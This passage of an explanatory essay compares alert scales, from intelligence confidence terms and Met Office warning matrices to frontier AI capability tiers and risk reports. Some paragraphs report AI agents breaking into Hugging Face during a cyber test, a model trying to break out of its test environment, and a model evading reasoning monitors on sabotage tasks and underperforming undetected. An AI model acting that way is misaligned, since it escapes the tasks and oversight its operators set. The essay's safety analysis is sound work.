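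The CIA meant that a laboratory origin was more probable than a natural one but that the evidence was poor. It didn't say how much more probable. "More likely than" isn't one of the directive's seven terms, and could mean any probability above 50 per cent if those are the only two explanations. The change may have been small. According to HealthDay, the CIA had reviewed existing data rather than new intelligence, and KSL's *CIA now says COVID-19 'more likely' to have come from lab* reports that the agency's former director, William Burns, had asked the analysts for a clear determination after years without one. The political scientist Daniel Drezner made a similar point about the Energy Department in *Intelligence is Not the Same Thing as Confidence*, complaining of a "hullabaloo" over one agency's modest shift.

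The most useful part of the 2021 summary may be its account of what could change the agencies' minds. They wanted data on the earliest patients, or proof that a laboratory in Wuhan had held the virus or a close relative before the outbreak, and they expected to need China's cooperation. Fortune (2025) reported officials saying that the question might never be resolved. These estimates therefore resemble the second warehouse, and a government deciding whether to tighten laboratory safety or regulate animal markets has little to gain from waiting for a better estimate.

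The public might still learn more. *Former CIA officer challenges secrecy over COVID origins records* (Kamb, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a retired CIA officer was disputing ODNI's claim that it could not release further records. Releasing them would let outsiders check the agencies' reasoning but would not give new evidence to analysts who had already read them.

### Whether to replace confidence levels

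Critics of confidence levels object that it is unclear what they measure. The National Intelligence University paper found that agencies used different criteria, that the same factors often determined both the confidence level and the probability, and that analysts seemed to choose "moderate" by default. It quotes one analyst who thought the agencies were trying to fit concepts that "require at least two scales" onto one.

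Probability ranges are one possible replacement: an analyst could write "50 to 70 per cent" when the evidence is good and "20 to 100 per cent" when it is poor. Friedman and Zeckhauser argue that if every value in a range is equally believable, both ranges amount to 60 per cent for anyone who has to act today. Their 2014 article proposes that analysts instead give one probability and describe its responsiveness.

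Their later article is less strict, and a case from 2007 shows why. Michael Hayden, then director of the CIA, briefed President Bush on a nuclear reactor that Syria was building at al-Kibar. Hayden was practically certain that it belonged to a weapons programme, but the CIA could not find the programme's other parts, so he gave the judgement low confidence. Bush replied that his policy allowed a pre-emptive strike only against an imminent threat, that low confidence made a strike hard to justify, and that he would not attack. Waiting also carried little risk, because the reactor was years from producing material for a weapon.

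The National Intelligence University paper calls the combination of "almost certainly" and "low confidence" nonsensical, but Hayden's briefing came close to that combination and made sense. A doctor can likewise be almost certain, without any tests, that a patient doesn't have a particular disease, just because the disease is rare. That is good enough for a simple bet, but people expect evidence about the particular case before bombing another country or convicting a defendant. Friedman and Zeckhauser therefore divide confidence into three parts: how reliable the evidence is, how widely reasonable analysts disagree, and how far new information could move the estimate.

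In 2016 they tested this division on 223 officers and officials at the National War College in Washington. In one scenario, analysts put the chance that hostages were in a compound at either 60 or 75 per cent, and the researchers separately varied what the analysts said about each part of confidence. All three parts affected how participants judged the decisions. This suggests that officials can use the extra detail. In a real crisis, however, analysts would first have to work out how far their estimate might move, which the researchers did for them in the experiment.

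Agencies also have practical reasons to keep the present system. British analysts use words because numbers could make judgements look more precise than they are. In 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for probability and letters for confidence in the sources. It dropped the experiment, although some later reports still used numerical odds. The National Intelligence University paper warns that even clearer guidance on the existing levels would need wide support across the agencies to avoid another round of revision and rejection. A new system would presumably need at least as much support. Responsiveness is also hard to estimate, because analysts must guess what a source who hasn't yet talked would say. Friedman and Zeckhauser answer that presidents already make this guess whenever they decide to wait, usually with less knowledge than their analysts.

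The British written statement is a good compromise, and more useful than the rating it accompanies. It lets analysts keep the familiar levels while saying what is wrong with the evidence and what would improve it. The detectives could write, "There is a 60 per cent chance that the paintings are in the warehouse. We have one informant and no sighting. A week of surveillance would probably settle it."

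## Checking what readers take the number to mean

Sherman Kent only found out that the phrase "a serious possibility" had misled people because a colleague happened to ask him about it. The designer of an alert scale can ask readers before publishing it what they think a level means and what they would do about it, though the answers to the second question are harder to improve.

### The UK risk register's matrix

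The UK's National Risk Register, a public list of emergencies the country might face, places them on a matrix of likelihood against impact. Its five likelihood bands run from less than 0.2 per cent to more than 25 per cent, and each is about five times as probable as the one below, but the 2017 edition numbered them 1 to 5. *How People Understand Risk Matrices* (Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues, 2021) tested how well British adults could use such a matrix.

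In the first experiment, 1,426 people answered questions about two imaginary floods. The researchers randomly gave each person one of four formats: a matrix with ordinary rectangular cells, one with square cells, a "logarithmic" one whose cells grew towards the severe corner, or a short paragraph of text. Most people could read off a flood's likelihood or say which flood was worse, and the average score on these questions was between 6.5 and 6.8 out of 8 in every format. They did much worse on 18 harder questions, such as which flood's likelihood the council had reduced more.

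| Format | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.6 |
| Square cells | 7.2 |
| "Logarithmic" cells | 7.8 |
| Text | 7.2 |

People got more than half of the harder questions wrong whichever format they used. Only the logarithmic cells led to significantly better scores than the text, by about half a question.

Some of the difficulty comes from the numbering. Suppose a council reduces one flood's likelihood from 10 to 2 per cent and another's from 0.5 to 0.1 per cent. On axes numbered 1 to 5, each flood moves down one step, although the first reduction is 20 times as large. In a second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, Sutherland and colleagues gave half of them axes labelled 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. On these, the first flood falls from 125 to 25 and the second from 5 to 1, so the difference is easy to see.

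The new labels raised the average score from 7.6 to 10.4, so the error rate fell from 58 to 42 per cent. The researchers had told both groups that each level was five times the one before, so people apparently needed the reminder on the axis itself. The improvement remained when the researchers left out the questions about how many times as likely one flood was as the other, whose answers people could almost read off the new labels. Changing the shape of the cells or moving the key onto the axes made much less difference. Even with the best combination of all three changes, people got nearly 40 per cent of the answers wrong.

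The new labels are suitable only for scales with regular steps. The register's impact scale is only ordinal, so printing "625" beside its top level would imply more than the assessors know. More participants said they preferred the old labels (42 per cent) than the new ones (35 per cent), although those who had just used the new labels liked both about equally.

The researchers also asked whether a council should spend money on making a flood one step less likely or one step less harmful. People slightly preferred to reduce the harm, and no format changed that preference. Both options reduced the expected loss by the same factor, so the answers can't show whether anyone decided better or worse.

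### One colour for two kinds of weather

The Met Office, the UK's national weather service, uses a matrix of likelihood and impact to choose between yellow, amber and red warnings. Red always means that dangerous weather is very likely. The *Weather warnings guide* explains that many yellow warnings mean a high likelihood of moderate disruption, while others mean a much lower likelihood of something far worse.

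The Met Office's *What are the National Severe Weather Warning Service Impact tables?* lists longer journeys and a few power cuts as moderate impacts of wind. The next level up includes slates coming off roofs and flying debris that could kill someone. Yellow can cover either level, so it fails the same-response test for a commuter, who should leave earlier in the first case but might only need to check tomorrow's forecast in the second.

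Each warning includes the matrix, with a tick in the relevant box, but readers see it only if they open the warning and then its "Further details" section. News reports and the Met Office's app typically show just the colour. The Met Office's *How are weather warnings categorised* describes the likelihood rating as the forecasters' "level of confidence" that the weather will affect people, which blurs the distinction between likelihood and confidence.

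The matrix changed in October 2026. According to Netweather's *Warning matrix update ensures UK alerts display accurately on smartphones and apps*, likelihood now runs from low to very high, with a percentage beside each word, and impact runs from minor to extreme. One reason was that Google's and Apple's alert systems read the impact word instead of the colour, and the old words had put British warnings in the wrong category. Another was that the weather and flood agencies had used their matrices differently. *Common Warnings Framework for flood risk in England and Wales* (Lattimore, Millard and colleagues, 2026) says that recent storms such as Bert had shown the need for consistent messages. The experiments on these warnings predate the change, so it is not yet clear whether the percentages help.

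### Whether people use the second dimension

*The effect of likelihood and impact information on public response* (Taylor, Summers and colleagues, 2023) reports a study from August 2019 in which 550 residents of London and of Yorkshire and the Humber saw wind warnings. One group saw only a colour: yellow, amber or red. The other two groups saw a red warning and two kinds of amber, one for a likely storm with moderate impacts and one for an unlikely storm with severe impacts. One of these groups read a sentence giving the likelihood and impact, and for the other the researchers added the matrix.

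Most people in the colour-only group understood the order of the colours, but 26 per cent were more concerned by yellow than by amber. The next table shows the average responses to amber, with severity and concern on a scale of 0 to 100 and intention to take precautions on a scale of 1 to 5.

| Amber warning | Format | Perceived severity | Concern | Intention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unspecified | Colour only | 54 | 54 | 3.2 |
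| Likely, moderate | Text | 56 | 51 | 3.1 |
| Likely, moderate | Text and matrix | 63 | 61 | 3.4 |
| Unlikely, severe | Text | 52 | 46 | 3.0 |
| Unlikely, severe | Text and matrix | 60 | 54 | 3.2 |

People responded differently to two warnings of the same colour, so they clearly noticed the second dimension. But they didn't judge the two dimensions separately. They rated the severe storm as slightly less severe than the moderate one, apparently because the warning said it was unlikely. They also trusted the severe storm forecast a little less.

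The matrix made people more concerned about the likely storm than the colour alone did, but it didn't significantly increase their intention to take precautions. For the unlikely storm, no format made a significant difference to intentions. The extra information didn't change any response to red warnings, where the colour already means that both likelihood and impact are high.

Lower concern about the unlikely storm isn't necessarily a mistake. If the storm is five days away, the best response may be to check the forecast again. Taylor and colleagues' main measure can't show whether the lower concern is a mistake, because it averages seven actions, including checking for updates, avoiding travel and protecting property. Someone who plans to check the forecast every hour and someone who plans to stay at home could get similar scores.

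The Leeds University Business School briefing *Using categories to communicate risk information* (2026) recommends telling people what to do about an unlikely but severe event, such as staying updated instead of acting immediately. This is sensible advice for any alert level that covers several kinds of hazard.

Readers can also make the opposite error and judge an event more likely because it is more severe. In *Do Advisories, Warnings, or Color Coding Matter to Risk Perception* (2022), Gulacsik, Joslyn and colleagues gave American emergency managers and members of the public a series of briefings about wind and snow. Both groups thought the events with greater impacts were more likely, whatever the format. Only 17 managers took part, but the public sample was larger.

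Forecasters can make the same error before a warning reaches anyone. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* (2024) reports two studies, with 363 participants in Southeast Asia, in which forecasters issued warnings denoting a higher likelihood when the impact was severe, even though the stated numerical probability was the same. Publishing two ratings will not keep likelihood and severity separate if forecasters have already let one affect the other.

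### Whether skiers underrate "considerable"

The steps between avalanche danger levels are also uneven, but most backcountry users surveyed by Morgan, Haegeli and colleagues saw the scale as linear, which puts level 3, "considerable", halfway between levels 1 and 5. Whether those users underrate level 3 depends on which level they compare it with.

In Swiss accident records, the risk at level 3 is about seventeen times the risk at level 1. Someone who assumes that level 3 is three times as dangerous as level 1 therefore underrates it by a factor of nearly six. But if the risk rose fourfold at every step, the five levels would stand at 1, 4, 16, 64 and 256. Level 3 would be only 6 per cent of the way from level 1 to level 5, and someone who placed it halfway would overrate it.

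The first comparison matters more to most skiers, who are deciding whether today is much worse than the quieter days when they have already gone out. A mark on a line from 0 to 100 can't show whether they make that mistake, because the line has no unit. It would be better to ask skiers how many times as likely an accident is at level 3 as at level 1, as Sutherland and colleagues did with floods.

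The Swiss records suggest that, although ski tourers could read the forecast, any extra care they took at level 3 fell far short of cancelling the extra danger. This doesn't prove that the tourers misunderstood the level, since some may have knowingly accepted more risk for better snow.

### Better understanding without better decisions

Mu, Kaplan and Dankers (2018), in *Decision making with risk-based weather warnings*, tested decisions more directly. Participants in a laboratory chose between paying for protection from a storm and taking the risk. One group saw the Met Office's coloured matrix with the relevant box ticked, another saw the matrix and the warning's colour but no tick, and the third saw only the colour. According to Taylor and colleagues' summary, the matrix improved understanding and trust but not scores on the decisions.

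Studies of real weather have found a similar result. *Responses to severe weather warnings and affective decision-making* describes a field experiment that compared warnings about the weather alone, such as wind speed, with warnings that also described its likely effects. Describing the effects didn't lead more people to change their behaviour, but a shorter time between the warning and the expected event did, which the study attributes to fear of an imminent threat. A survey after a British windstorm in 2017 found that people in amber areas saw more risk than people in yellow areas but did not report acting differently, although some had misread the warning map.

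Other experiments did find a change. Gulacsik and colleagues asked participants to recommend actions for a community, from posting on social media to opening an emergency operations centre, and told them that stronger actions cost more. Colour-coding the impact led members of the public to recommend stronger action for the more serious events. The proposed hurricane scale that Mol, Collins and their colleagues tested also made people more inclined to evacuate for some storms.

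These results may differ because people respond more to a higher alert level than to an explanation of the same level. The new scale in the hurricane experiment raised the overall level, whereas the Met Office matrix explained a colour that stayed the same. The experiments also differ in hazard, country and task, which might explain the results instead.

The hurricane study is the closest recent comparison between a combined level and separate ratings, but it didn't test each on its own or record what people do in real weather. A study that did both would be more useful than another comprehension test.

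### A test for a new scale

A designer could run the following test before publishing a scale.

1. **Choose the hazards.** Take two hazards that share a level but need different responses, and two from neighbouring levels. For each, have officials write down the right action before the test begins.
2. **Recruit the people who will use the scale.** Include more than one region, because Londoners in Taylor and colleagues' study were more concerned by amber warnings than people in Yorkshire and the Humber. Analyse experienced users separately.
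3. **Assign four groups at random.** Show one the level alone, one the likelihood and impact alone, one all three, and one all three with an instruction.
4. **Set the tasks.** Ask how likely and how severe each hazard is, and how many times as likely one is as another. Then have people choose from a list of actions with realistic costs. Gulacsik, in *The Impact of Color-Coded Uncertainty on Understanding and Decision-Making*, used forty virtual storms, and a series like this can show whether people's choices save money over time.
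5. **Reproduce the published layout.** If the details will be behind a link, put them behind a link in the test and record how many people open it.
6. **Measure the choice of action first.** Count how many people choose the right action for each hazard, and add up the cost of their decisions. Treat comprehension, concern and trust as secondary measures.
7. **Follow up after launch.** When a real warning ends, ask people what they did, and check their answers against records such as traffic counts where possible.

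The group that sees only the level can't distinguish the two hazards that share it, so its answers show which one readers prepare for by default. The other groups' answers show whether the extra information corrects that default.

The designer should also decide in advance what counts as failure. For example, a format might fail if fewer than 70 per cent of readers choose the right action for either of the two hazards at the same level, or if more than 10 per cent are more worried by a lower level than by the next one up. The Met Office's yellow and amber would have failed the second condition in 2019, when 26 per cent of readers were more worried by yellow than by amber. Stricter limits make sense where a wrong choice could kill someone.

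Designers should add detail to an alert level only if it passes a test, such as raising the share of people who choose the right action by at least 10 percentage points over the level alone. A test needs about 475 people in each group, or 1,900 across four groups, to have a 90 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 60 to 70 per cent. If the detail improves comprehension but not the choice of action, the designer should try a clearer instruction before adding another dimension.

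## What AI capability tiers measure

Companies that build advanced AI models also publish alert levels. In most of their schemes, the level mainly describes what the model can do. Someone who reads that a new model is "High" in cybersecurity can't tell this from the word alone, because, like "yellow" in a wind warning, it could also mean that harm is likely or that it would be severe.

The levels are part of a safety framework, a document in which a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models) sets out which abilities would make a model dangerous, how it will test for them, and what it will do if it finds them. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* recommends that developers choose thresholds in advance, commit to specific safeguards at each one, and be ready to pause if the safeguards aren't in place. In *Common Elements of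 Frontier AI Safety Policies*, the evaluation group METR compared such frameworks and found that eight included conditions for halting development.

Tiers let a company decide in advance how much protection a model will need, rather than when the model is finished and the company is under pressure to release it. New Zealand's aviation authorities set the size of a volcano's restricted zone in advance for much the same reason.

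### From capability to harm

An AI model's abilities lead to harm only through a chain of further conditions:

1. **Capability:** what the model can do, such as finding flaws in well-protected software.
2. **Access:** who can use the model, and which computers and tools the model can reach.
3. **Attempt:** whether a user, or the model itself, tries to do something harmful.
4. **Safeguards:** whether refusals, monitoring or other measures stop the attempt.
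5. **Damage:** how much harm follows if nothing stops it.

Realized risk depends on every link. Suppose two models can help people forge invoices. Model A is mediocre at it and open to the public. Model B is much better, but only 500 vetted customers can use it. The last column shows what would happen if somebody stole model B and put it online without its safeguards.

| | Model A | Model B | Model B, stolen |
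|---|---|---|---|
| People with access | 1,000,000 | 500 | 1,000,000 |
| Attempts a year, at 1 per 10,000 people | 100 | 0.05 | 100 |
| Share of attempts the safeguards miss | 50% | 10% | 100% |
| Success rate of those attempts | 10% | 80% | 80% |
| Loss per success | $20,000 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Expected loss a year | $100,000 | $800 | $16 million |

A capability tier would rank B above A, although A's expected loss is 125 times as large. The tier would still be important to a security team, because it identifies the model whose theft would do the most harm.

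### Anthropic's AI Safety Levels

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 introduced AI Safety Levels, modelled on laboratory biosafety levels. Level 1 covered systems that posed no meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program. Level 2 covered models that showed early signs of dangerous abilities, but these abilities were not yet much use in practice. Level 3 covered models that substantially increased the risk of catastrophic misuse compared with a search engine or a textbook, or that could act on their own to a limited degree.

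Each level also referred to a set of safeguards, so "level 3" could mean a dangerous model or the safeguards around it. This made it awkward to describe the most important situation, a level 3 model with level 2 safeguards. Biologists avoid this problem by using separate scales, with risk groups for organisms and biosafety levels for laboratories.

Anthropic made a similar separation in October 2024. From then on, its AI Safety Levels referred only to safeguards, and separate capability thresholds determined which safeguards a model needed. In May 2025, the company applied level 3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the threshold for help with chemical, biological and similar weapons, although it had not established that the model had done so. The level therefore indicated how well Anthropic was protecting the model, and only indirectly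 how dangerous the model might be.

In 2025, Anthropic noted that capability thresholds don't naturally group into levels. A model might be capable enough in biology to need stronger protection against people trying to build biological weapons, yet still be poor at AI research, and one overall level would hide the difference. Anthropic's 2026 policy relies more on written risk reports.

### How "High" changed its meaning at OpenAI

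OpenAI's first Preparedness Framework, from December 2023, scored each model as Low, Medium, High or Critical in four areas: cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy. It scored the risk both before and after safeguards, and the highest of the four area scores set the overall level. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, was Medium overall because it narrowly reached Medium for persuasion, although it was Low in the other three.

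The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) dropped the two lowest levels and the score for risk remaining after safeguards. High and Critical now describe capability alone. A High capability significantly increases the risk from existing ways of causing severe harm, while a Critical one could create an unprecedented way of causing it. OpenAI counts harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

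| | 2023 framework | 2025 framework |
|---|---|---|
| What the level rates | Risk, before and after safeguards | Capability |
| High | If still High after safeguards, OpenAI could develop the model but not release it | OpenAI can release the model once it has sufficient safeguards |
| Critical | If still Critical after safeguards, OpenAI had to stop developing it | The model needs safeguards during development as well |

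The labels stayed the same, so readers who knew the 2023 rules could easily misunderstand later announcements. In 2023, a final score of High meant that a model was too dangerous to release. In July 2025, OpenAI released ChatGPT Agent with a High rating for biology, which the new rules allowed.

Dropping the Low and Medium levels was less of a loss. In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz concedes that they arguably did nothing, since everyone agreed that OpenAI could release Medium models, but he found them useful for comparing models. A published test score can reasonably serve that purpose, but a level on an alert scale should change what somebody does.

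The 2025 framework also gives the same word different consequences in different areas:

| High capability in | What OpenAI requires |
|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry | Security against theft, and safeguards against misuse before release |
| Cybersecurity | Both of these, and safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour before large-scale internal use |
| AI self-improvement | Security against theft |

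A bare "High" therefore fails the same-response test for an OpenAI safety engineer. "High in cybersecurity" comes much closer to passing.

### The first Critical model

On 7 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model it was still developing. Under the test in OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model is Critical if, without human help, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected systems, or if it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack when given only a general goal.

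"Cannot rule out" expresses a degree of confidence. OpenAI raised its precautions because it had become less sure that the model was below the threshold, and said so publicly. It paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began monitoring every use in which the model could take actions.

In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the evidence about Astra as reasons for slowing down, including a two-week pause in some training. Astra had no part in the break-in and later became the first model that OpenAI rated Critical, its top rating, so the agents did their damage before any model had received that rating.

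By 1 September the evidence was stronger. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that in expert tests the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company concluded that Astra did meet the Critical threshold, but that its safeguards reduced the risk enough for release. It released the model two days later.

OpenAI's results show why capability and risk can move in opposite directions. GPT-5.6 Sol, the previous model, was rated only High.

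| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol (High) | Astra (Critical) |
|---|---|---|
| Refused forbidden cyber requests designed to get round its training | 59% | 91.5% |
| Tried to break into surrounding systems instead of doing its task | 56% | 0% |

The second test was artificial, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. Astra did better on both tests, which concern the safeguard and attempt links of the chain, but it also gives an attacker more help when it fails to refuse. Sol let through 41 per cent of the forbidden requests and Astra 8.5 per cent, or about one-fifth as many. With equal access and attempts, Astra would still be the greater misuse risk if each request it let through did, on average, more than about five times as much harm as each one Sol let through. The tests can't determine whether Astra is the greater risk, because real attackers may behave differently and other safeguards would stop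 some of them.

According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), Astra is better than Sol at controlling its written reasoning, which the company's monitors read for signs of misbehaviour. Astra could evade the monitors on some sabotage tasks when testers pushed it to.

OpenAI measured the capability results it published for Astra using the fuller access it gives selected security workers. Ordinary users get a more restricted version, but the Critical rating is the same for both groups because it applies to the model.

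### The unfinished rewrite

The 2025 framework required OpenAI to halt further development of a Critical model until it had specified adequate safeguards. The company paused some work, moved other work to more secure systems, and described its new controls in a series of posts. That may have been sensible, but it was more flexible than most readers of the 2025 text would have expected.

In August OpenAI promised to revise the framework to cover safeguards across training and release, but it doesn't appear to have published a third version by early December. It is also working towards safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that the risk of an activity is acceptable. It has published initial guidelines for what they should contain. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says it will be hard to make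 them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* organised the safeguards by stage: containing models during research, testing their alignment before staff use them, and protecting against misuse and misbehaviour after release.

A safety case can cover every link in the chain, including access and attempts, but it is long and, like a volcano bulletin, helps only people who read it.

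### Google DeepMind's critical capability levels

Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), which covers Google DeepMind's models, separates capability from risk more explicitly. A critical capability level is the minimum set of abilities a model would need to cause severe harm through a particular route if nobody took precautions. Google defines these levels for weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and automated AI research. In April 2026 it added tracked capability levels, which mark less advanced abilities that could still cause significant harm.

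Google first measures a model's abilities against the levels, which it calls assessing "inherent risk". If the model has reached a level, Google applies safeguards and then judges the residual risk, considering how well the safeguards work, how widely it plans to release the model, and how often similar harm has happened before. For critical levels, it supports this judgement with a safety case. Google also sets alert thresholds below the critical levels to give warning before a model reaches one.

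Residual risk can also depend on competitors. If other companies' public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, Google may conclude that its own release adds little risk. This reasoning makes sense for deciding whether one more model would do harm, but it doesn't measure the total danger, and every company could make the same argument.

The next table sorts the schemes by the links they rate. It includes the "risk tiers" in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European rules.

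| Scheme | What the level itself rates | Where other links come in |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Capability and required safeguards | Possible damage helps define the levels |
| Anthropic, from October 2024 | Safeguards | Capability thresholds determine the level a model needs |
| OpenAI, 2023, final score | Capability and safeguards together | Possible damage helps define the scores |
| OpenAI, since 2025 | Capability | A separate review judges whether safeguards are sufficient |
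| OpenAI's 2026 risk tiers | Mostly capability | A separate judgement covers the scale and probability of harm |
| Google, 2026 | Capability | A separate assessment covers safeguards, access and past incidents |

None of these levels directly rates how many people have access or how likely they are to attempt harm.

### Do the tiers confuse capability with risk?

The names of capability tiers can lead readers to mistake them for levels of risk. In December 2025 OpenAI said that it was planning as though each new model could reach "high" levels of cybersecurity *capability*. Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) changed this to a level of *risk* in its headline. People misread software severity scores in the same way. One article can't show how common the mistake is, but OpenAI has encouraged it by calling a list of capabilities "risk tiers".

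Those tiers are also only loosely tied to the size of the harm. The 2026 document counts an incident as severe if it kills more than 50 people or costs $1 billion, while the 2025 framework requires thousands of deaths or injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The financial cut-offs differ by a factor of at least 200, yet the 2026 document's top two tiers for biological weapons describe almost the same abilities as High and Critical in the 2025 framework. If OpenAI had calculated each tier from the harm it wanted to prevent, such different cut-offs would probably have produced different tiers.

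A second complaint, that safeguards follow from the capability level whatever the likelihood of harm, is less persuasive because developers have to build safeguards before release, when nobody knows who will try to misuse the model. A cautious company may reasonably prepare for any attack that the model makes possible. The drawback is that some safeguards will turn out to be unnecessary. OpenAI estimates that its expanded monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing it monitors, and warns that its safety checks will sometimes interrupt legitimate work.

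The most serious problem is that a reader who sees only "below threshold" could take it to mean that a model is safe. Under its framework, Google considers the risk from a model acceptable if the model reaches none of the levels, because it should lack the abilities needed to contribute substantially to significant or severe harm. That reasoning applies only to the harms the levels cover. In the invented example, model A might be below every threshold and still cost the public $100,000 a year. Google has other safety rules for lesser harms.

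Capability still has a great practical advantage because a company can test it before release. It also sets an upper limit on some harms. If a model can't help a novice make a weapon, it doesn't matter how many novices have access or how badly the safeguards work.

However, testing can set this ceiling too low. Users may later find better ways to draw out a model's abilities or connect it to more powerful tools, so OpenAI treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do. A model might also underperform deliberately, and Astra could do this undetected when testers told it to. These are good reasons to set alert thresholds well below the dangerous level, as Google does.

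On balance, criticism about conflation applies much more to the labels than to the procedures behind them. Both OpenAI and Google judge the remaining risk separately before they release a model with dangerous capabilities. The public usually sees the capability level without that judgement of the remaining risk.

### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A company could set its limits in terms of risk instead. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, describe one possible limit, under which a model must not add more than a given number of percentage points to the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. Other industries have limits of this kind. American aviation rules allow failures that would prevent a safe landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of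 the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million.

Koessler and colleagues compare three kinds of threshold:

| Threshold | Advantage | Weakness | Suggested use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power used in training | Easy to measure early | A very poor guide to risk | Deciding which models need closer study |
| Capability | Easier to test than risk | Leaves out access, attempts and society's defences | Triggering safeguards |
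| Risk | Measures what society cares about | Estimates are very unreliable | Helping to set capability thresholds |

One argument for risk thresholds is that deaths or dollars can be compared across cyberattacks and biological weapons, whereas a "High" rating may stand for far more danger in one area than in another. Koessler and colleagues also note that developers have tended to ask whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm without asking how likely that is, which can make thresholds too strict. Choosing a limit in advance makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it has found is acceptable.

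A company that must stay below a risk limit has an incentive to produce low risk estimates. Somebody also has to decide how much risk to accept in return for the benefits, and Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimacy to do so.

They therefore recommend that companies define risk thresholds, use them to help set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The forged invoices show how the second step could work. Suppose the public will accept expected losses of $50,000 a year. Of the 100 attempts on model A, 50 get past the safeguards, and each success costs $20,000. If p is the success rate,

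50 × p × $20,000 ≤ $50,000, so p ≤ 5%.

The company would set its capability threshold at a 5 per cent success rate in forgery tests, so Model A, at 10 per cent, would exceed it. Safeguards that missed a tenth of the attempts would raise the threshold to 25 per cent, and the company could release the model. If twice as many people tried forgery the following year, the thresholds with and without safeguards would both halve, even though the model had not changed.

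A capability threshold is only as good as its assumptions about access, attempts and safeguards, so a company should publish those assumptions and check them after release. In cybersecurity, companies may be able to estimate the number of attempts from monitoring. For biological weapons, there is so little history that such an estimate could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, which is the best reason for relying on capability there.

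Developers have moved partway towards this recommendation. OpenAI says in its governance document that it now estimates both the severity and the probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over a model. The document gives no numerical limit on the probability of such harm, so outsiders can't check whether a model with "acceptable" residual risk would meet a standard like the one for aircraft.

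## Reporting AI risk separately from AI capability

In February 2026 Anthropic began publishing its own judgement of the risk that remains once its safeguards are in place. Version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy introduced periodic risk reports, which cover four threats and rate each in words such as "low". These ratings are closer to what readers want to know than a capability level is, but they are much harder for outsiders to check.

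### Why Anthropic stopped prescribing future safeguards

Under the earlier policy, Anthropic implied that it would pause if it couldn't provide the safeguards that a model's capabilities required. It still uses its AI Safety Levels to describe protections on existing models. For future models, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, calls lists of required controls "overly rigid" and instead asks for a strong argument that a model won't make catastrophe significantly more likely.

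In announcing the change, Anthropic (2026) said that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high either. Longer laboratory trials were also ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time the trials finished. It might also be impossible for one company alone to build some of the safeguards planned for later levels, and governments had moved slowly. Anthropic feared that if it stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace of AI development.

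Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund of the research centre GovAI report a further justification in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. They explain that crossing a threshold could trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that it had crossed one. New Zealand's volcanologists felt a similar pressure when they voted on alert levels.

Risk reports reduce this pressure by attaching fewer consequences to the rating. The policy requires no particular action when a rating rises from "very low" to "low". A report needs approval from the board and an oversight trust only if Anthropic's decision to go ahead depends heavily on the argument that other developers' models pose much of the risk anyway. Anthropic can therefore be more candid, but a higher rating also commits it to less.

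Williams and Freund were at first rather negative about the change, mainly because Anthropic had dropped the implied pause. They think a pause would cause more alarm than a report that admits to an unacceptable risk and still defends releasing the model. They became more positive mainly because the risk reports and a new public list of safety goals make the company more transparent. They were also less worried than others about losing the pause, since they had already doubted that Anthropic would use it, and the old policy had an escape clause for cases where competitors lacked similar safeguards. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, concedes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people could easily have thought the old commitments were binding.

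### The four ratings

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) rates the company's activities as a whole rather than a single model. For each threat, it describes how harm might happen, what the models can do and tend to do, and which safeguards are in place, then gives an overall rating.

| Threat | February rating | What the rating mainly rests on |
|---|---|---|
| Sabotage by an AI model inside a powerful organisation | Very low but not negligible | No sign of dangerous goals, plus monitoring |
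| Automated research that speeds up technology dangerously | Very low | The model is far from able to do it |
| Known types of chemical or biological weapon | Very low but not negligible | Safeguards against misuse, since the best model knows a lot of biology |
| New types of chemical or biological weapon | Low, with substantial uncertainty | The model isn't yet able to help enough |

The second and third ratings are nearly the same, but the rating for automated research will stay accurate until models improve, while the one for known weapons could suddenly become wrong if a safeguard failed. Something like this seems to have happened. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post on the blog ai.rud.is, Anthropic disclosed in August that it had overlooked an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that block dangerous requests. It raised its rating for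 known weapons, though no higher than "low".
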